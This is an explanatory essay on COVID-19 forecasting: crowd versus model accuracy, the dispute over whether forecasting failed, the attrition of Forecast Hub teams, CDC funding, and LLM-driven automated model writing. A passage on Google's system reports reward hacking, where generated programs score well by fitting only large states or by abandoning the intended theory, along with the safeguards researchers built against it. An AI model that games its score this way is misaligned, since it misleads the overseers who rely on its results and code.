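A person can change a forecast within minutes of hearing about a new lockdown, without rewriting any code. Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich used this advantage by surveying infectious-disease modellers 13 times between February and May 2020 and averaging their answers into one forecast. The average was more consistently accurate than any single expert, although it was rarely the best forecast on a given question.

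Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020 to predict the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. Each person also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The experts were more accurate and judged their own uncertainty better than even the most numerate laypeople, but they still substantially underestimated the pandemic. Nobody updated these answers, so they were eight months old by the date they described.

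Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected new predictions every week for 21 weeks from October 2020. Participants used a website to set a central forecast and a range, and the team averaged their forecasts. The table compares this crowd forecast with the median of the other teams' models in the German and Polish Hub, whose score is set to 1. It also includes two of the team's own models, built with EpiNow2. All the forecasts are for two weeks ahead.

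| Forecast | Relative WIS, cases | Relative WIS, deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Model that projected the latest R | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that predicted deaths from cases | not used | 1.22 |
| Median of other teams' models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The crowd did best on cases. Like the models, it failed to predict the November 2020 turning point in Germany, but it adapted fastest afterwards. Bosse and colleagues suggest that participants knew about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and stricter rules for testing on 11 November, which the models did not account for. The crowd did worse on deaths, perhaps because it is hard to work out in one's head how many of this month's cases will lead to deaths next month.

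The participants were also much too confident. Their 90% intervals for cases contained 55% of outcomes at two weeks and 38% at four weeks. Widening people's intervals automatically might therefore improve their scores with little extra work.

These results come from 32 participants, most of them based in Britain, and the typical forecast combined predictions from only six. More than half of the participants submitted just once. The only two who took part every week were also study authors, so keeping a crowd forecasting can be at least as hard as maintaining a model.

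### The argument that forecasting had failed

*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) argued in June 2020, before most of these evaluations existed, that epidemic forecasts had a poor record and that governments had done serious harm by trusting them. John Ioannidis is an epidemiologist at Stanford University, and Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner are statisticians who had worked on both tests of IHME's intervals.

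"Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed" starts with predictions that were badly wrong. New York's governor had said that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. A Massachusetts General Hospital model warned that reopening Georgia could lead to more than 23,000 deaths within a month. Georgia reopened, and 896 people died in that month. The New York figure is weak evidence of failure because it was an upper limit for planning. The Georgia projection is stronger evidence, because it was about 26 times too high even though its main condition, reopening, was met.

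But a list of failures taken from news reports can't show how often forecasts fail. The 25 June version even includes a correct prediction, made by a Harvard professor on 10 June, that US deaths would pass 200,000 in September. The article listed it as a failure because daily deaths had fallen since then, with a note that the final number would be added later.

Ioannidis and colleagues then argue that even short-term forecasts based directly on data had failed, citing mainly the two tests of IHME and other early models. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, replied in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) that IHME's flaws were not representative of more serious statistical models. He disclosed that he had worked with the first author of an Imperial College paper that he defended. He also pointed out that Ioannidis had estimated in April that fewer than 40,000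 Americans would die that season. The 25 June version of Ioannidis and colleagues' article acknowledges that forecasts by one of its authors had failed too.

The later evaluations support Gelman on weekly deaths, since two-thirds of the models beat the baseline and the ensemble beat it everywhere, but they support Ioannidis and his co-authors on cases. In their first version, dated 11 June, Ioannidis and his colleagues also complained that eight models in the US Hub disagreed by a factor of 4.5 about deaths only about three weeks ahead, with forecasts from 2,419 to 11,190. This was a good reason not to rely on any single model, but it did not mean that a combination of them would fail.

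The article lists many causes, including poor data, the assumption that everyone mixes equally, hidden code, and pressure on modellers to agree with one another. Many have at least a partial remedy, but the authors think there is none for the way small errors compound in a model of exponential growth.

*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) examined that problem further. Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, a book about rare and extreme events, had been debating Ioannidis. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), both men saw a failure in forecasting. Ioannidis thought forecasts were necessary but unreliable, while Taleb objected to basing decisions on any single number.

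Taleb's argument starts from a simple growth equation, in which deaths after t weeks equal today's deaths multiplied by e^(rt). Suppose nobody knows the growth rate r exactly, and the possible values follow an exponential distribution with an average of m per week. Then:

probability that deaths grow more than x-fold = x^(−1/(m × t))

If m is 0.1, the chance of more than tenfold growth is negligible after one week, 0.3% after four weeks and 10% after ten. By week ten, the extremes are so large that the average outcome is infinite, so forecasting it is meaningless. Taleb and colleagues conclude that officials should prepare for the extremes.

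Ioannidis and colleagues answered that serious modellers already forecast a full range of outcomes. They also objected to Taleb and Cirillo's evidence that pandemics are this extreme, because it came from the 72 most noticed epidemics in history and left out countless small outbreaks. Real epidemics eventually reach a limit, even though the growth equation has none. Taleb and Cirillo's argument is strong against a single number for the final death toll of a new pandemic, but much weaker against a range for next week's deaths, a kind of forecast that researchers have since checked thousands of times.

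The most serious criticism is that wrong forecasts led to long lockdowns and half-empty hospitals, which did more harm than good. Accuracy scores can't settle this, because it also depends on why governments acted and what would have happened otherwise. Taleb and colleagues add that people may react to a forecast in ways that make it wrong. Ioannidis and his co-authors worry that modellers will use this defence to explain away every failure, and it cannot excuse bad next-day forecasts like IHME's.

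The two sides disagreed less about March 2020 than their tone suggests. Ioannidis and his co-authors accepted that an immediate lockdown made sense when so little was known, but wanted governments to reconsider as better data arrived. They thought abandoning epidemic forecasting was unrealistic, and recommended that modellers publish full ranges of possible outcomes and keep checking their models against results. The US Hub was already collecting such ranges every week, and they called its website "very useful" in the first version of their paper.

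## Keeping updates going when the authors leave

The 79-week test of US death forecasts included only teams that submitted regularly, and many did not. By the time the original US Hub closed in 2024, most of the models on its public list had stopped submitting forecasts. The ensemble continued without them, but it needed some teams to keep forecasting, hospitals to keep reporting and staff to run it every week.

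### How long teams kept submitting

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's community page lists 107 models, with the number of forecasts from each and the date of the latest. Two are the Hub's own ensembles, and both ran to the end. The table shows how many of the other 105 had stopped by each date.

| Date | Models that had stopped | Share of the 105 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 18 | 17% |
| End of 2021 | 43 | 41% |
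| End of 2022 | 72 | 69% |
| End of 2023 | 93 | 89% |
| Before the final deadline, 29 April 2024 | 95 | 90% |

Ten team models were still running at the end, including one from the CDC. For five of the ten, teams had submitted 73 forecasts or fewer, so at one a week those submissions probably began in late 2022 or later. Northeastern University had submitted 209 forecasts from its model, about four years of weekly forecasts.

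These figures overstate how many teams gave up, because some only replaced a model. One Health Trust, a research organisation, sent four forecasts from one model, then continued with a new version built with Johns Hopkins University. The University of Southern California dropped a variant of its model in November 2020 but kept the main one going until February 2023. Other teams left the Hub but kept forecasting elsewhere. Imperial College London sent its last file to the Hub in June 2020 but published its own weekly forecasts until November.

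The list also omits the University of Massachusetts model that came second to the ensemble in the 79-week test. It doesn't give starting dates either, and the number of forecasts is a poor substitute because some teams submitted more than once a week. Youyang Gu, for example, sent 177 in about six months. Still, 14 models have fewer than ten forecasts, and three have only one.

Having a large employer did not guarantee that a team would keep submitting forecasts. Walmart's data scientists sent 31 forecasts and stopped in April 2021, while Robert Walraven, who is listed under his own name, sent 129 and continued until September 2022.

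### Why they stopped

The list doesn't include reasons, but the dates suggest that loss of data was one. Seventeen models had their last forecast submitted between 5 February and 19 March 2023, more than in any other period of that length. For eight of them, this was at the 6 March deadline, the last before Johns Hopkins University ended its daily counts of cases and deaths on 10 March. The Hub and many teams relied on those counts. Some of the teams that stopped might have left that spring anyway, and seven of the 17 models had stopped before March. But a team whose program read the Johns Hopkins file would have had to find another source and adapt its model to it, three years into the pandemic. Loss of data also ended the daily updates of the Swiss hospital forecast.

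Money and time also mattered, as they did for the London group whose computing grant expired and the British academics who wanted to return to their usual research. The Hub's evaluation papers made many forecasters co-authors, but university teams still had little academic reason to continue, because submitting the same kind of forecast every Monday rarely produces anything new to publish.

Several companies also took part, none of which had epidemic forecasting as its main business. Walmart left first, followed by the consultancy Oliver Wyman in June 2021, Google in December 2021, Facebook in January 2022 and Microsoft in March 2023.

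Modelling also became harder. In spring 2020 a team could assume that nearly everyone was susceptible. By 2022 it had to allow for vaccination, earlier infections, fading immunity and new variants, all of which differed from state to state. Los Alamos stopped its original growth-rate model in September 2021. Los Alamos and Northern Arizona University later submitted 30 forecasts from another model, CModel_SDVaxVar, whose name apparently refers to vaccines and variants. Those forecasts stopped in June 2022.

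The Los Alamos modellers were still forecasting in 2026, but for influenza rather than COVID-19. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists their partnership among the contributors of influenza forecasts, along with Columbia University, whose listed COVID-19 model had stopped in March 2023.

### Fewer models in California

California's experience shows what happens to an ensemble when contributors are missing. In June 2020 the state's health department launched CalCAT, a website that compiled forecasts, mostly from academic groups, for the state, its regions and its counties. Officials used it alongside other evidence when deciding on stay-at-home orders and mask rules.

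In *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*, White, McCorvie and colleagues (2023) checked CalCAT's predictions of the number of patients in hospital between February 2021 and February 2022. Only three outside models consistently covered counties during that year. The department added a fourth of its own, Simple Growth, which assumed cases would keep growing or shrinking at the rate implied by the latest estimate of R. CalCAT's ensemble took the median of the forecasts available each day and smoothed the result.

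Fewer forecasts were available during the Omicron wave, when hospitals were under heavy pressure, and in the thinly populated north of the state. The ensemble did worse in small counties, partly because fewer models covered them. After White and colleagues accounted for missing forecasts, some individual models were consistently more accurate than the ensemble.

To rank the models for each county and day, they gave the best forecast a score of 1, the others lower scores, and any model without a forecast a zero. With four models, one that came third every day would score the same as one that came first on half the days and made no forecast on the rest. During Omicron, the ensemble had the highest total in 22 of 55 counties, and Simple Growth had the highest in 20.

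Simple Growth therefore succeeded partly because it was available every day, but it was also accurate. In Trinity County, one of the smallest counties, it had the lowest two-week error on most days of the Omicron period. A health department that depends on outside modellers can protect itself with little effort by running one simple model of its own, since an official can keep such a model going without its original author.

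### The Hub's move to the CDC

The original COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped accepting forecasts on 1 May 2024, again around the time of a loss of data. The federal requirement for hospitals to report COVID-19 admissions had lapsed a few days earlier and did not resume until November. The Hub's remaining models needed those admissions counts because Johns Hopkins had stopped supplying data on cases and deaths.

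The CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics (CFA) runs the successor Hub. A review of its 2024/25 season by Delphi, the forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, begins with forecasts dated 20 November 2024, so the weekly ensemble seems to have lapsed for more than six months. A permanent agency can replace volunteers, but it could not forecast hospital admissions while hospitals were not reporting them.

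The new Hub is smaller than the old one, for which 37 primary models predicted deaths in a typical week between 2020 and 2022. In mid-October 2026, 12 groups contributed 13 forecasts of hospital admissions to the new Hub, according to CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026). The ensemble predicted about 3,600 admissions for the week ending 24 October, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800.

In February 2026 the Hub added forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19. These visits tend to rise one to two weeks before admissions, so they offer some of the early warning that case forecasters lacked in 2020. But only three groups supplied the four forecasts in October's ensemble, so one group must have supplied two. If that group left, the ensemble would lose half its forecasts.

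Some of the old Hub's contributors moved to the new one. Four of the 20 models in Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026) share names with models active in the old Hub's last week, from Northeastern, Indiana University, Carnegie Mellon, and One Health Trust with Johns Hopkins. Public agencies now make forecasts as well as collect them, with five of the other models coming from CFA itself and one from California's health department.

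A small pool of models can still produce a good ensemble. Delphi found that in 2024/25 teams submitted far fewer models for COVID-19 than for influenza, yet the COVID-19 ensemble had the lowest average WIS, at 35.2. The best single model, from the University of Massachusetts, scored 37.8, and Delphi's own scored 44.8.

Delphi's account also shows how much manual work goes into a forecast that has run for years. During the season, the group built extra models in response to new data. It changed one of them on 8 January because the model no longer matched the latest count, and it gave its models different weights in different states. Delphi released all of this under the name CMU-TimeSeries, which it calls "a moving target".

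### Money, staff and data at the CDC

CFA pays some outside modellers, which removes one of the main reasons for leaving. For example, Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) credit a CFA cooperative agreement and a National Institutes of Health grant with supporting *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*. The centre also publishes weekly estimates of R for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), and a yearly winter outlook, as CDC's *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season* describes. But a cut to one agency's budget can end both its contracts with outside modellers and the jobs of its own staff.

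Congress kept the CDC's core public health funding nearly level for fiscal 2026, at $9.227 billion, 0.2% less than the year before (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The administration's 2027 request would cut the agency's programme funding by 18%, from $6.71 billion to $5.48 billion. The figures for the request come from the CDC's budget table, which adjusts earlier years for a planned reorganisation.

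Forecasting would fare better than most of the agency under that request, though CFA would lose its separate budget. According to NACCHO, the association of county and city health officials, the plan merges CFA and a data-integration programme into the CDC's wider effort to modernise public health data. The three together would get $280 million, an increase of $65 million. Health organisations asked Congress for $495 million for the same three activities, including $100 million for CFA, in a letter published by NEHA, an association of environmental health professionals.

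Staffing is a weakness across the CDC. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reported in October that the agency had cut 30% of its workforce more than a year earlier and was slow to hire again. That figure covers the whole agency, and CFA was still publishing the ensemble that month.

The data also have gaps. In the last week before the October forecast, fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete reports, both nationally and in 31 states. The CDC warns that this could make the forecasts less reliable. Reporting is mandatory again, so the remaining problem is getting hospitals to comply on time.

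### Letting software write the models

Most of the work in a Hub forecast is building and adjusting the model. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that automates much of this work.

It builds on ERA, the system behind the disputed forecasts for 2024/25. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, explain the search:

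1. Researchers define the task, supply the data and choose a score, such as WIS. They can add ideas, for instance a summary of a published method.
2. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes a program that makes the forecasts.
3. The system runs the program in an isolated environment and calculates its score.
4. The system chooses one of the programs written so far to work on next. It favours those with good scores but sometimes picks one that it has explored less.
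5. The language model rewrites the chosen program, and the new version becomes a branch of the old one. The system then repeats steps 3 to 5.

The branches form a tree, which lets the system go back to an earlier program when one approach stops improving. Suppose the first program has an error of 40. One rewrite lowers it to 36, and another raises it to 41. Later versions of the better program get stuck at 35. A system that only revised its best program would stay at 35, but a tree search can return to the program with an error of 41, whose later versions may reach 30.

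For each forecast period in 2024/25, ERA searched for a new model instead of only refitting the old one, and chose the candidate that had done best over the previous six weeks. Choosing by recent accuracy is risky at turning points, as the US Hub found with Karlen-pypm in the Delta wave. Bracher and Funk note that for 2025/26, Google's team combined several of the machine-written models instead of picking one.

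The team also had to prevent reward hacking, in which programs get good scores in unhelpful ways. In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which measures proportional error, prevented it. Suppose a program predicts 400 admissions in California when 500 occur, and 4 in Vermont when 8 occur. In raw counts, its errors are 100 and 4, so improving the Vermont forecast would barely change its score. On a logarithmic scale, the errors are 0.22 and 0.69, so a program can't score well by fitting only the largest states.

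Their other safeguard was an automated judge that checked whether a program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to use. Without this check, a program could end up using whatever predicted best instead of the theory, and people reading its code would get a false idea of how it worked.

### The live test in 2025/26

In November 2025, Google began sending weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions for every state to the CDC's forecasting challenge. It joined the COVID-19 Hub late that year and also submitted to a new hub for RSV. The forecasts were made live, so the outcomes could not have leaked into them.

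The combined forecast matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for all three diseases. Google Research (2026) reports that by late April 2026 it was at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. RSV had no public leaderboard, but the company's own analysis gave a similar result. Bracher and Funk, who had rejected the claimed gain for 2024/25, call the live performance convincing and cite the completed study as ranking the system first for all three diseases.

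The RSV result is the most relevant to a new epidemic because RSV forecasters had much less past data than influenza forecasters, and COVID-19 teams had almost none in spring 2020. But RSV returns in a fairly regular season, which a new virus would not do, so the RSV test was still easier than forecasting COVID-19 in March 2020.

The leaderboards calculated WIS on a logarithmic scale, the same kind of scale that worked best in Google's tests, so teams that had tuned their models to raw counts may have been at a disadvantage. Nicholas Reich, who runs the leaderboards, was also a consultant to the project and is a co-author of the paper. Since the hubs publish every forecast, other researchers can recalculate the scores with a different measure.

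### What the software still needed

ERA can help continue a model after its authors have gone, a problem that open code alone did not solve. In the 2024/25 study, Aygün's team gave it only the short public descriptions of eight models from the COVID-19 Hub. It wrote a working version of each, and six scored better than the original teams' submissions. That comparison used revised data, so the better scores may again reflect leakage. Even so, ERA produced runnable programs from descriptions far too short for most outsiders to work from.

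The two versions that did worse lacked outside data that the original teams had used, and software that can rewrite a missing model cannot recreate that data.

The system also depended on people. Google names five who led the forecasting work, including Reich, who had been forecasting epidemics since long before the pandemic. Researchers chose the score and designed the safeguards. Many of the ideas came from methods that other forecasters had developed, described and tested in public. Without the hubs, there would have been no common format, weekly deadline or competing forecasts to compare the result with.

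Other developers are also trying to automate data collection. *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that covers more than 50 infectious diseases. The platform checks official sources on their publication schedules, compares each release with its stored records, and adds new figures and revisions. When it has enough historical data, it tests more than 30 forecasting models on the latest observations and uses the one with the smallest error. When it has less, it uses a language model to assess the risk based on official reports, without making a numerical forecast.

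EpiGuard also saves the steps that worked for one disease and region as written procedures for later use. This addresses a common cause of lost forecasts, the departure of the person who knew how to download and clean the data. The platform improved on the strongest rival forecasting systems by an average of 9.68% on Chinese data and 14.04% on American data. Those tests used officially released records rather than forecasts submitted to a hub in advance, so they are weaker evidence than Google's live season. EpiGuard also picks its model by recent accuracy, so it has the same risk at turning points.

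Both systems still need an owner who will pay for the computing and fix what breaks. Google had already left the Hub once. Its cloud division and Harvard submitted 69 forecasts from one model to the original Hub, the last on 19 December 2021, as Omicron was spreading across the United States.
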